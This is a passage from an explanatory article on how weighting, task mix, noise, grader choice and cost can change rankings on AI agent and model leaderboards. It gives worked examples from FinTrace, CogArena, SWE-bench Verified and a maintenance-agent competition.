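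The nine scores are public, so anyone can check whether these tests could have changed the leader. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks first, dominates 8 of its 12 rivals, including second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its closest rival that it doesn't dominate is GPT-5.4, which scores higher on the correctness of the final answer and on reaching it in few steps. By the flip distance calculation, GPT-5.4 draws level only after about 26 percentage points of weight have moved, raising the weight on correct answers from 11% to 37%. Dropping one metric moves 11 points and the larger of the two regroupings moves 17, so no reweighting that Cao and colleagues tried could have put GPT-5.4 first.

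This is good evidence that the leader is secure, but the calculation is better evidence than the tests were. The calculation also shows that second place is less secure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 0.013, and moving eight points of weight from steady progress to brevity reverses their order. When Cao and colleagues gave equal weight to the computed metrics and the metrics graded by a language model, Sonnet stayed ahead by about 0.002. The two models did swap when the researchers changed the grader from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was grading itself and its rivals, to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Changing the grader swapped two pairs of neighbouring models, and no change of weights swapped more than one pair.

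FinTrace also has a small hidden weight of the kind described earlier. The language model grades from 1 to 5, and Cao and colleagues divide the grade by five, so the worst possible grade becomes 0.2. Stretching the grades over the full range from 0 to 1 would make each graded point count a quarter more. Recalculating the scores this way leaves the order of all 13 models unchanged.

### When unfinished work counts

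*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that control a web browser behave like people in ten psychology experiments. Its composite score gives 15% to finishing the experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to reproducing human patterns of behavior, such as cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated. The study ran four inexpensive models ten times on each experiment.

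The ranking stayed the same under three other weightings. Two of them shifted ten points of weight, and the third shifted 50 by putting all the weight on the human-like patterns. Neighbouring models' scores were between 7.6 and 16 points apart under every weighting, so a flip was unlikely.

However, the order changed when Fernandez and colleagues changed which sessions they counted. Many sessions ended before the experiment did, often because the agent declared that it had finished. Qwen3-VL comes last with 26.4 when every session counts, but with the same weights it scores 48.3 and passes GPT-5.4 nano for third place when only sessions with enough data to judge the agent's behaviour count. On those sessions, putting all the weight on the human-like patterns lifts it to second.

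The weights also determine whether Qwen3-VL outscores a script that presses random keys, which Fernandez and colleagues included as a reference. The script finishes every experiment, because it never stops early, and earns a composite of 31.3, compared with 26.4 for Qwen3-VL. With all the weight on human-like patterns, the script gets 18.4 and Qwen3-VL gets 22.8.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 16 research agents on the breadth and depth of reports the agents wrote from web or encyclopedia searches. Breadth measures how many of a topic's main directions a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows each one. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two for each report, averaged across reports. Huang and colleagues report that the ranking stayed stable when they varied all the parameters of these metrics.

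The published averages allow a separate check on how the balance between breadth and depth affects rankings. Claude Opus 5 is first on both, so it stays first under any weighted average of the two. Of the 120 pairs of agents, 94 keep their order under any weights and 26 can flip. Grok 4.5 is second overall but fifth on depth alone, where o3 Deep Research is second. Perplexity's research agent is sixth overall, third on depth and eleventh on breadth.

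### A competition decided by its scoring rule

The least stable ranking comes from a competition that Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*. Teams built agents for industrial maintenance jobs, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. On the planning track they could edit only the code that draws up a plan, and on the execution track only the code that carries it out. Everyone had to use the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. Of 149 registered teams, 11 finished with a score on both tracks.

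Each track's score was 60% performance on public tasks, 30% performance on hidden tasks and 10% a measure of semantic similarity called t-match. The final score was 40% planning and 60% execution. These are the top four:

| Place | Team | Planning | Execution | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smart Maintenance Crew | 56.528 | 57.318 | 57.002 |
| 2 | WaterLevel | 60.049 | 54.593 | 56.775 |
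| 3 | LostSouls | 51.857 | 51.869 | 51.864 |
| 4 | BlueCube | 60.049 | 46.406 | 51.863 |

With two components, the threshold formula from earlier applies. WaterLevel leads by 3.521 on planning and Smart Maintenance Crew leads by 2.725 on execution, so WaterLevel would win if execution had less than 56.4% of the weight, 3.6 percentage points below the official 60%. With equal weights, WaterLevel would have won by 0.398. Third and fourth place swap at an execution weight of 59.99%, about 0.01 percentage points below the official weight.

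The organisers also mistakenly left t-match on a scale from 0 to 1, while the public and hidden scores run from 0 to 100. As a result, t-match added at most 0.05 points to a track score, despite its nominal weight of 10%. Multiplying it by 100, as the organisers presumably intended, also makes WaterLevel the winner, by 0.126.

Patel and colleagues then varied the execution weight and the scale of t-match together, and the official winner stayed first in 44% of the 80 combinations. Kendall's tau between the official ranking and the alternatives averaged 0.61, so about a fifth of the pairs changed order in a typical combination. The 44% depends on which combinations they included, just as the 38% in Sha and Zhao's test depends on α, but the 3.6 points don't depend on any such choice.

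### The tests side by side

| Test | Systems ranked | Components | Weight change tried | First place | Rest of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 language models | 6 tests | 10,000 random weightings, moving 11 to 67 points on average | Changed in 12% to 63% of draws | Not reported for random weights |
| Gao and colleagues | 50 agents | 4 factors | One weight changed by 10 points | Unchanged among software engineering agents | Nobody moved more than one place |
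| Lau and colleagues | 9 models in one agent program | 6 categories of criteria | Three other importance scales, or one category tripled (27 points at most) | Unchanged | Third and fourth swapped in 5 of 9 tests |
| Cao and colleagues | 13 models with the same tools | 9 metrics | One metric dropped, metrics regrouped (17 points at most), or the median | Unchanged | At most one swap of neighbours |
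| Fernandez and colleagues | 4 models in one agent program | 3 levels | 10 points, or everything on one level (50 points) | Unchanged | Unchanged when all sessions count |
| Huang and colleagues | 16 research agents | Breadth and depth | Parameters of the two metrics | Reported stable | Reported stable |
| Patel and colleagues | 11 teams using one model | 2 tracks | 80 combinations of track weight and t-match scale | Changed in 56% of combinations | Average tau of 0.61 |

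Adding up the last two columns doesn't give a general flip rate, such as two tests in seven, because these papers aren't a random sample of leaderboards and "stable" means something different in each row.

### Why the results differ

The size of the weight change explains much of the difference between published results. Most of the agent benchmarks moved between 10 and 27 points of weight. Sha and Zhao found a new leader in 38% of draws, but those draws moved 33 points on average. For changes of about 11 points, their figure is 12%. At that rate, a short series of tests can easily miss the problem. If a leaderboard is exactly as fragile as theirs and its makers try eight different changes of about 11 points, the leader stays first in all eight 36% of the time (0.88⁸), assuming the results are independent. The makers could then report a stable winner in good faith.

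The size of the weight change can't be the whole explanation, though. Fernandez and colleagues moved 50 points of weight without changing the ranking, while 3.6 points were enough to change the winner of the maintenance competition. Whether a ranking flips depends on how the change compares with the distance to the nearest flip, which varies widely. That distance is about 6 points for Claude Code in AgentPulse's coding category and 26 for the leader of FinTrace. On the published averages, no change of weights would displace the leader of DRBench Pro.

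That distance depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much the components disagree. In the competition, the leader's margin was small and the components disagreed, because some teams were good at planning and others at execution. Of the 55 pairs of teams, 23 (42%) would change order under some division of weight between the tracks, compared with 22% of pairs in DRBench Pro and one pair in 21 in StoreBench.

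A ranking can be stable in practice even when its components disagree. In FinTrace, 53 of the 78 pairs can be reversed by some set of weights, a higher share than in the competition, but many of those reversals need weights that nobody would want. Qwen-3.5-9B came last but has perfect scores on two of the nine metrics, because it calls so few tools that it never repeats a call or takes an unnecessary step. It could win only if a leaderboard gave most of its weight to avoiding wasted effort.

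Agreement between components doesn't guarantee that the leader will stay first either. All six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard correlate positively across the 4,576 models, yet the leader still changed often. The number of entrants probably matters most here, because the leader has to stay ahead of every rival and a crowded leaderboard has many close behind. If each rival had an independent 1% chance of overtaking the leader after a random change of weights, three rivals would unseat it in 3% of cases and forty rivals in 33%. Real rivals aren't independent, because a change that helps one model usually helps others like it, but having more of them still makes a change of leader more likely. CogArena has only four models, at least 7.6 points apart, so its leader has few rivals and none close behind.

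People who test their own weights may choose tests that they will pass. In six of the seven papers, researchers tested a scoring rule that they had designed or run themselves, and four of those six report an order that barely changes. The other two don't fit a simple explanation of bias. Patel and colleagues reviewed their own competition and reported that most of the alternatives to its scoring rule produced a different winner. Gao and colleagues reported that their composite had almost no correlation with SWE-bench, and said that they may weight benchmarks too lightly for readers who care mainly about capability.

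It is more plausible that some tests are too easy without anyone having cheated. Moving a weight ten points in either direction is a natural choice, but it is often too little to change a ranking. Researchers introducing a benchmark also have an obvious reason to mention a robustness test that went well. Publishing the component scores mostly solves both problems, because anyone can then calculate the smallest weight change that would flip the ranking, as was possible here for FinTrace and the competition.

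### A high tau can hide a new leader

Most of these papers summarise stability with Kendall's tau, which is hard to compare between lists of different lengths. Among BankerToolBench's nine models, a single swap between the nearly tied models in third and fourth place brought tau down to 0.944. When Sha and Zhao dropped one redundant test from the Open LLM Leaderboard, tau was almost the same, at 0.946, but the leader fell to fourth.

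For the same reason, FinTrace's worst tau, 0.974, reflects a single swap in a list of 13. Because tau ignores where a swap happens, Cao and colleagues also report whether the top three and top five stayed the same, and Lau and colleagues report whether the leader did. Both measures are more useful than tau to someone choosing an agent.

The three measures answer different questions, and a ranking can do well on one and badly on another:

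| What changed | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| A new leader, high tau | Open LLM Leaderboard with one test dropped |
| Same leader, swaps just below it | BankerToolBench |
| Same leader, swaps in the middle | FinTrace with regrouped metrics, where eighth and ninth place traded |
| A new leader, low tau | The maintenance competition, in most of the 80 combinations |

A buyer choosing one agent needs to know which agent ranks first and how much the weights would have to change for its nearest rival to overtake it. Someone making a shortlist of five cares about which agents drop out of the top five. When Cao and colleagues removed the metric for using few steps, Kimi K2.5 (official score 0.643) fell out of FinTrace's top five and Qwen3.5-397B (0.639) replaced it. Tau over the whole list is mainly useful to researchers who want to know whether two scoring rules measure roughly the same thing.

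### From language models to agents

The arithmetic of reweighting is the same for language models and agents, but the 38% figure comes from one set of entrants on six tests. The tests consisted of questions, with no tools or long tasks. The set was also unusual in having thousands of entrants, including many obscure variants. An agent leaderboard typically has dozens, so if crowding is the main cause of the flips, reweighting should usually be less likely to displace its leader.

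Rankings on agent leaderboards could also flip more often than they did in these tests. Only Sha and Zhao's test reweights separate benchmarks, the kind of scores that the Intelligence Index combines. Four of the studies grade the same work in several ways, which makes their rankings more stable, because an agent that builds a bad spreadsheet tends to lose marks in every category. Separate agent benchmarks may disagree more. Six models led at least one of the nine evaluations in the October Intelligence Index, and none of these published tests shows how the rankings on such an index change under random weights. Agent leaderboards can also be crowded at the top when one model enters at several effort settings and takes several neighbouring places.

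The tests also differ in what varies between entrants. BankerToolBench, FinTrace and CogArena compare language models and hold the agent program or the tools fixed, so they are only partly tests of agents. DRBench Pro includes one model, Qwen3.8 Max, in two settings. It ranks fourth of 16 with the researchers' own search program, which uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and thirteenth with its maker's web search. The marking scheme also comes from Wikipedia, which probably helps the first version. Changing the setup had a much smaller effect in BankerToolBench. Lau and colleagues ran two of the models in three agent programs, and the scores changed by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

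The maintenance competition instead held the language model fixed while the teams changed the code around it. It had the smallest gaps and the most flips of any agent test. One competition with 11 ranked teams can't establish that this is typical. It also had only 11 hidden tasks on each track, so solving one more execution task added roughly 1.6 points to the final score, about seven times the winner's margin. But many companies choose between agents built on the same few models, and for them this competition may be a closer guide than a leaderboard of thousands of language models.

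## Task mix and measurement noise

A plain success rate is a weighted average too, although nobody chose its weights. If a benchmark takes its *N* tasks from several sources, an agent's overall rate is

rate = (n₁/N) p₁ + (n₂/N) p₂ + …,

where nᵢ is the number of tasks from source *i* and pᵢ is the agent's success rate on them. Each source's weight is its share of the tasks, which often just reflects how many usable tasks the makers found there.

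SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. The task counts below come from *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of lightweight coding agents. The last two columns show the effect of weighting every repository equally instead of every task.

| Repository | Tasks | Weight in the plain rate | Equal repository weights | Value of one task under equal weights |
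|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 46.2% | 8.3% | 0.04 points |
| SymPy | 75 | 15.0% | 8.3% | 0.11 points |
| Sphinx | 44 | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.19 points |
| Seven others | 8 to 34 each | 29.4% in total | 58.3% in total | 0.25 to 1.04 points |
| Seaborn | 2 | 0.4% | 8.3% | 4.2 points |
| Flask | 1 | 0.2% | 8.3% | 8.3 points |

In the plain rate, every task is worth 0.2 points. Brand and Denain (2025) criticised the benchmark's reliance on a few codebases in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, because the five largest supply over 80% of the tasks. A team that doesn't work on web frameworks like Django has good reason to want different weights.

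If every repository has equal weight, the single Flask task counts as much as all 231 Django tasks. Equal weights also make the score noisier. If all tasks were equally unpredictable, the score would be about as precise as a plain success rate on 73 tasks.

### When two scores are too close to call

The 500 tasks are a sample of the bugs an agent might have to fix, and another 500 would give a somewhat different score. For an agent that solves 79%, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 7 points wide.

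Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to distinguish them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) makes this comparison for the 134 SWE-bench Verified entries with published results for each task. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks. Both solved 378, both failed 86, and each solved 18 of the remaining 36.

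McNemar's test treats each task that only one of two agents solves as a coin toss. If there are *d* such tasks, an agent must lead by about 1.96√d tasks before luck is an unlikely explanation. Between neighbours in the top thirty, the median *d* was 61, which requires a lead of about 15 tasks, or 3 points. The median lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

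The same test can separate agents when the benchmark is larger and their abilities differ more. On SWE-bench's Test split, which has 2,294 tasks and entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, the test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Liu and colleagues also stress that two agents the test doesn't separate may still differ in ability, but the data can't show which is better.

A rank flip between two agents with close scores is weak evidence about the weights, since luck may have produced the original order. For example, in an older study of language models, *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to every question in four benchmarks, 100,000 times. The top two models changed places in about half of the draws on ANLI, a 1,200-question test of logical inference, but there were almost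 no reversals on a news summarisation benchmark.

Ailem and colleagues present this as a check on the assumption that all questions count equally. Drawing random weights for individual questions is also a standard way to measure sampling noise, called the Bayesian bootstrap. By that measure, a 50% reversal rate means the top two were tied.

### Huang's procedure

The sign-flip radius described earlier is one part of a longer procedure that Huang proposes for deciding whether a leaderboard supports the claim that agent A is better than agent B:

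1. State what the claim is about: the two agent configurations, the target mix (the weight of each group of tasks), who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the smallest gap that matters.
2. Check common support, which means that both agents have results in every group that the target mix includes. If one agent never ran on a group, there is nothing to reweight.
3. Multiply each agent's success rate in each group by the group's target weight, and add the results.
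4. Put an interval around the gap by bootstrapping. A computer redraws the tasks at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the gap, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.
5. Declare a winner only if the whole interval is on one side of zero and the estimated gap is at least 2 percentage points.
6. Go through five verdicts in a fixed order and report the earliest one that applies.

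The 2-point margin is a default for cases where nobody has worked out what switching agents would cost. It applies to the estimated gap, not the interval, so a declared winner's true lead may be smaller than 2 points.

Huang tested the verdicts on simulated benchmarks with two agents and four groups of tasks, where the right answer was known. Each scenario had 300 benchmarks.

| Verdict, in order | What it means | Correct in simulation |
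|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | An agent has no results in part of the target mix | 100% |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert labels and an automatic grader pick different winners | 100% |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points | 95.7% |
| Target-sensitive | The target mix gives a clear winner opposite to the published order, or clearly moves the gap by more than 2 points | 98.3% |
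| Stable | None of the above | 99.7% |

The verdict "underpowered" comes before "target-sensitive", so a pair that is too close to call never counts as evidence that the task mix decides the winner. "Underpowered" is a little misleading, though, because if two agents really are one point apart, more tasks won't make the gap reach the margin.

The rule for target-sensitivity also has to allow for uncertainty, so it calls a pair target-sensitive only if reweighting moves the gap by an amount whose interval has a lower end above the margin. In the stable scenario, where one agent was better in every group, this rule was right in 99.7% of the 300 simulations. A simpler rule, which requires only the estimated movement to exceed the margin, was right in 84.3%. In the other 47 simulations, pairs were wrongly classified as target-sensitive because of noise.

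Reweighting is still useful when the target weights are known. In another simulation, each of four agents had its tasks split 45%, 30%, 20% and 5% across four groups, and the goal was to estimate the agents' scores with the groups weighted equally. Reweighting cut the average error from 1.8 points to 1.3.

### SWE-bench Verified with equal repository weights

Huang applied the procedure to the same 134 entries, using equal repository weights as the target, and the largest change in any score was 12.0 points. The few tasks from small repositories can account for much of a change that large. An agent that solves the Flask task, both Seaborn tasks and half the tasks in every other repository gains about 8 points from equal weights.

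Equal weights also produced a new leader. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the two entries tied at 79.2%, fell to 76.8%. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code went from 78.8% to 78.0% and took first place. The ranks flipped, but the new gap of 1.2 points is below the margin. The intervals are 69.0% to 83.3% for the Claude entry and 69.4% to 84.6% for TRAE, about twice as wide as those for the plain rate.

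The ten entries with the highest plain rates make 45 pairs. Equal weights changed the gap between the two entries by at least 1 point in 38 pairs and by at least 5 points in 7. But only 5 pairs were stable and 1 was target-sensitive. The other 39 were underpowered, so the data couldn't show that either entry led by a practically meaningful margin.

Even the 5 stable pairs are stable only when each pair is tested separately. With 45 comparisons at the 95% level, about two would look decisive by luck even if all ten agents were equal. Huang therefore also calculated wider intervals, designed to hold for all 45 pairs at once, and all of them included zero. This stricter test suits a claim about the whole top ten. A buyer who had already narrowed the choice to two agents would need only the narrower interval for that pair.

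Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They repeatedly redrew the tasks for a snapshot of 173 entries and ranked the entries each time. Each of the two tied leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. At the 80% level, both leaders could rank anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 entries shared the top tier. Keeping the mix of repositories fixed changed the results little.

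They also estimate that the leaders' 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high. The top score in a long list of noisy scores is probably inflated by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

The size of the tier depends on the method, and at the 95% level it grows from 13 entries to 24. The redrawn benchmarks also have 268 tasks instead of 500, which probably spreads the ranks too widely. Xu and colleagues use fewer tasks because ordinary bootstrapping handles ties badly. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated models that were truly tied and found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true rank only 66% of the time. Their own intervals, built from tests on pairs of models, contained it 98% of the time.

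### Noise that redrawing tasks misses

All of these analyses take each agent's recorded results as given, but an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to always choose the most likely next word didn't remove the variation.

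*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested models that solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks, so the best agents' scores may vary between runs by a different amount. Still, a 2-point difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one agent is better. A power analysis from these experiments found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

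Newer benchmarks have begun to report both kinds of noise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), with 100 coding tasks and five runs of each, gives one interval for the choice of tasks and another for variation between runs. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will do on other work needs the interval for tasks, because the interval for runs only covers repeated attempts at the same tasks.

Confidence intervals do not account for faulty tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed had serious flaws, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark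 "Flawed". OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

A test that every agent fails doesn't change their order, but an agent that remembers a fix can rank above an equally able one that doesn't. The SWE-bench Verified results are therefore good evidence of how small a difference between agents a 500-task benchmark can detect, but weaker evidence of which agents are better.

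### Three other benchmarks

AgentRewardBench collects attempts by web-browsing agents and expert judgements of whether each attempt succeeded. It covers four groups of tasks, and Huang analysed 1,302 attempts by four agents. One agent, Llama 3.3, had no attempts in one group of visual tasks, so the data did not support comparing all four agents on all four groups. Huang weighted the remaining three groups equally.

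The order of the agents stayed the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 33.9% to 30.0% and GPT-4o from 32.8% to 27.6%, which widened Claude's lead from 1.1 points to 2.4. Of the six pairs, four were stable and two were underpowered. Huang then varied the weights 1,000 times around equal weighting, and Claude ranked first every time. In a tenth of the draws, however, its lead was 1.65 points or less, below the 2-point margin.

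Replacing the experts' labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini, an AI judge, did change the winner, putting GPT-4o first. The judge passed 18% of the attempts that the experts had failed, while the benchmark's automatic checks failed 42% of the attempts that the experts had passed. Each substitute reversed the order of one of the six pairs. As in FinTrace, the choice of grader affected the order more than the weights did. Huang could correct the average bias of both substitutes, but only because AgentRewardBench has expert labels for the same attempts.

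DataAgentBench, which tests agents on questions about data, and Open Agent, a leaderboard that combines several agent benchmarks, publish less detail. Their leaders also kept first place under equal weights:

| Benchmark | Groups weighted equally | Largest change in a score | Leader | Unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 repositories | 12.0 points | Changed, by less than the margin | 39 of 45 |
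| AgentRewardBench | 3 groups of tasks | 5.1 points | Same | 2 of 6 |
| DataAgentBench | Datasets | 9.2 points | Same | 10 of 28 |
| Open Agent | Benchmarks | 2.7 points | Same | 0 of 66 |

The last column doesn't rank the four benchmarks fairly, because Open Agent's 66 stable pairs passed an easier test than the SWE-bench pairs did. Open Agent publishes only totals for each benchmark, so Huang could check whether leads held up across benchmarks but couldn't resample individual tasks.

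### What noise does to flip counts

Changing the weights can often reverse the order of two equally good agents. Suppose two agents have the same ability on every repository in SWE-bench Verified, and their results differ only by chance, on about 60 of the 500 tasks. By a rough calculation, switching from the plain rate to equal repository weights would reverse their order about one time in three. The two scores depend on largely different tasks, since Django accounts for nearly half of the plain rate but only a twelfth of the equally weighted score, so a lucky lead in one only partly carries over to the other.

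Several of the flips in the previous section were probably of this kind, including the swaps between BankerToolBench's third and fourth models and the change of winner in the maintenance competition. The 38% of random weightings that changed the Open LLM Leaderboard's leader also include any in which the old and new leaders were too close to tell apart.

Composite scores of separate benchmarks are also noisy, and the weights affect how noisy they are. The Intelligence Index includes three small tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, with between 40 and 70 tasks each. Leaving aside AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating needs a different calculation, the choice of tasks gives the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. The three small tests have 35% of the weight but contribute about three quarters of that noise. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels some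 of it, but a one-point lead is still hard to distinguish from luck.

A large flip distance doesn't protect a ranking from noise, either. An agent that solves one more task than its rival in each of the 12 repositories dominates it, so no weights can reverse them. Yet its lead is only 12 tasks, and two agents that differ on 61 tasks need a lead of about 15. A firm order therefore requires both a gap larger than the noise and a flip distance larger than any reasonable disagreement about the weights:

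| | Gap larger than the noise | Gap within the noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Large flip distance** | Firm order | Possibly luck, whatever the weights |
| **Small flip distance** | Each agent is better at something, and the weights decide | Too close to call, so a flip means little |

Only the bottom-left case is evidence that the choice of weights matters. For example, an agent might lead by 18 points on one half of the tasks and trail by 10 on the other. With the halves weighted equally, it leads by 4 points overall, which can be large enough to be a real difference, but shifting a little over 14 percentage points of weight to the second half reverses the order.

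A buyer still has to choose between two agents when their scores don't settle which is better. The higher-scoring agent is the better choice if everything else is equal, but its score doesn't justify paying much more. Huang found on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, that counting cost could change which agent came out ahead.

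## Combining success with cost, time and reliability

Benchmarks made of test questions mostly produce percentages, so a composite of them at least combines scores in the same unit. An agent also costs money to run, takes minutes or hours, and may fail at a task it completed earlier. Success, cost, time and consistency have no common unit, so the weights determine how much of one offsets a given amount of another. A 20% weight on cost, for example, determines how much additional success offsets an extra dollar spent, even if nobody calculates the figure.

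*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) recommends reporting the raw measures before combining them, because a total can hide a burden that has moved from one person to another. For example, an agent that uses fewer tokens lowers the token bill but may leave its user with half an hour of checking.

### Lambda as a price

The simplest way to combine success with cost is

utility = success − λ × cost,

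where λ (lambda) is the amount of success a buyer would give up to save a dollar. At λ = 0 only success counts. As λ rises, cheaper agents overtake better ones.

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis began publishing the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index. Three of the models then available show how the choice depends on λ, here in index points per dollar:

| | Index score | Cost per task | Utility at λ = 1 | Utility at λ = 4 | Utility at λ = 20 |
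|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 | **54.2** | 48.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | 54.0 | **51.0** | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 | 44.0 | 43.8 | **43.2** |

GPT-5.5 scores one point less than Opus and costs $0.79 less, so it becomes the better choice once λ passes 1 / 0.79, or about 1.3 points per dollar. DeepSeek scores 11 points less than GPT-5.5 and costs $0.95 less, so it becomes the better choice of those two once λ passes 11 / 0.95, or about 11.6. This is the same calculation as for two components of a composite score, with cost as one of them.

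The scores are rounded to whole numbers, and Artificial Analysis describes GPT-5.5 as within a point of Opus, so the true threshold for switching from Opus to GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.3. The threshold for switching to DeepSeek is between about 10.4 and 12.8. These figures also reflect a single point in time, as Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests in the index, and all three developers' prices and models keep changing.

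Few buyers know their λ in index points, but many can say what a finished task is worth to them. Suppose a success is worth *V* dollars, a failure does *F* dollars of damage, and the agent succeeds with probability *p* at a cost of *c*. The average gain per task is

pV − (1 − p)F − c = p(V + F) − F − c.

Dividing by V + F and dropping the constant leaves p − c / (V + F), so λ = 1 / (V + F). If one index point meant one more success per 100 tasks, which is only roughly true, Opus would be best when V + F was above about $79, and DeepSeek when it was below about $8.60. Suppose two buyers each gain $5 from a finished task. If failures cost the first buyer nothing, λ is 20 points per dollar and DeepSeek is best. If the second pays $100 to clean up after each failure, λ is just under 1 point per dollar and Opus is best.

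Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks, so every task counts equally, while the index score weights the evaluations. In version 5.0.1, the 3,000 factual questions of AA-Omniscience make up 58% of the tasks but have 15% of the weight in the score. If Artificial Analysis still calculates cost this way, short questions pull the average well below the cost of a long agent task.

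Time works the same way, with a second weight, μ, in points per minute. Opus took 6.4 minutes per task in June and GPT-5.5 took 3.7, counting only the time the model spent producing text. If someone on $60 an hour waits for each result, every minute adds $1, and the full cost per task is $8.18 for Opus and $4.69 for GPT-5.5. Opus is then worth choosing only when V + F exceeds about $349, up from $79.

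Huang applied the same formula to tau2-bench's simulated customer service, ignoring time. Among four agent configurations with results in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest utility until λ reaches 0.0514 (5.14 percentage points of success per dollar), where o4-mini overtakes it. Claude is therefore the better choice only if V + F is above about $19.50 per conversation.

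The threshold is a point estimate, and no two of the four configurations differed clearly in success rate. If Claude's lead is due to chance, the cheaper o4-mini is the better buy at any positive λ. The threshold also applies only to each system's main run setting. On the telecom tasks, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four settings. Huang also found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. A buyer who can recognise a good answer can get much of that gain by paying for retries, but a comparison based on the cost of a single attempt leaves this out.

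### Formulas that hide the price

Many scores include a price without stating it in dollars. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares models that play economic games and calculates a "net gain",

g = (v + λ(1 − c)) / (1 + λ),

where *v* is the game result and *c* the inference cost, both rescaled from 0 to 1. It fixes λ at 1, which gives results and cheapness 50% of the weight each. But it rescales cost by the range of token prices among the models in the comparison, so a new entrant can change what a dollar is worth, as with any normalisation by range. If prices run from $0.10 to $10 per million tokens, a gain of 0.10 in the game result offsets a price difference of $0.99. Add a model that costs $50, and the same gain offsets $4.99, though λ is still 1.

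*From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) reports much more stable rankings for people working with AI agents. Its productivity score is standardised quality minus standardised cost, where cost is the number of tokens the user writes plus a weighted number of the agent's tokens. The rankings stayed strongly correlated when that weight varied from 0.5 to 2, at 0.77 or higher on one dataset and 0.93 or higher on the other. This is decent evidence that the balance between the two kinds of tokens matters little. Every version gave standardised quality and standardised cost equal weight, so this test doesn't show whether the balance between quality and cost matters.

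*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, scores a failed attempt zero and a successful attempt with the reference amount of effort one. Extra tool calls and turns reduce the score exponentially. The penalties for them come from a statistical model fitted to pairwise comparisons of attempts, which is better grounded than picking a number.

As *RideWay* acknowledges, the exponential form still matters when scores are averaged over tasks. Suppose one agent completes two tasks with excess costs of 0 and 2, and another completes each with an excess cost of 1. Their total excess is equal, but the uneven agent has an average score of 0.57 and the other 0.37, because the average of e⁰ and e⁻² is greater than e⁻¹.

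Dividing success by cost ranks models without setting an explicit price on success. In June, DeepSeek scored 1,100 index points per dollar, GPT-5.5 about 56 and Opus about 31. This ranking would be the same for someone sorting spam and someone filing tax returns. A model that scored 10 points at half a cent per task would rank above DeepSeek, with 2,000 points per dollar, even though it would fail most tasks.

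### The Pareto frontier

A leaderboard can show which systems are worth considering at some price, without setting a single price. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems for which no other system is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. All three models in the June example are on the frontier when compared only with one another, because each lower-scoring model also costs less.

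Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) marks the frontier of accuracy and cost on each of its benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that this frontier is often steep, so the last few points of accuracy are expensive. In one comparison, an agent cost $1,577 to run, about nine times as much as another whose accuracy was within two percentage points.

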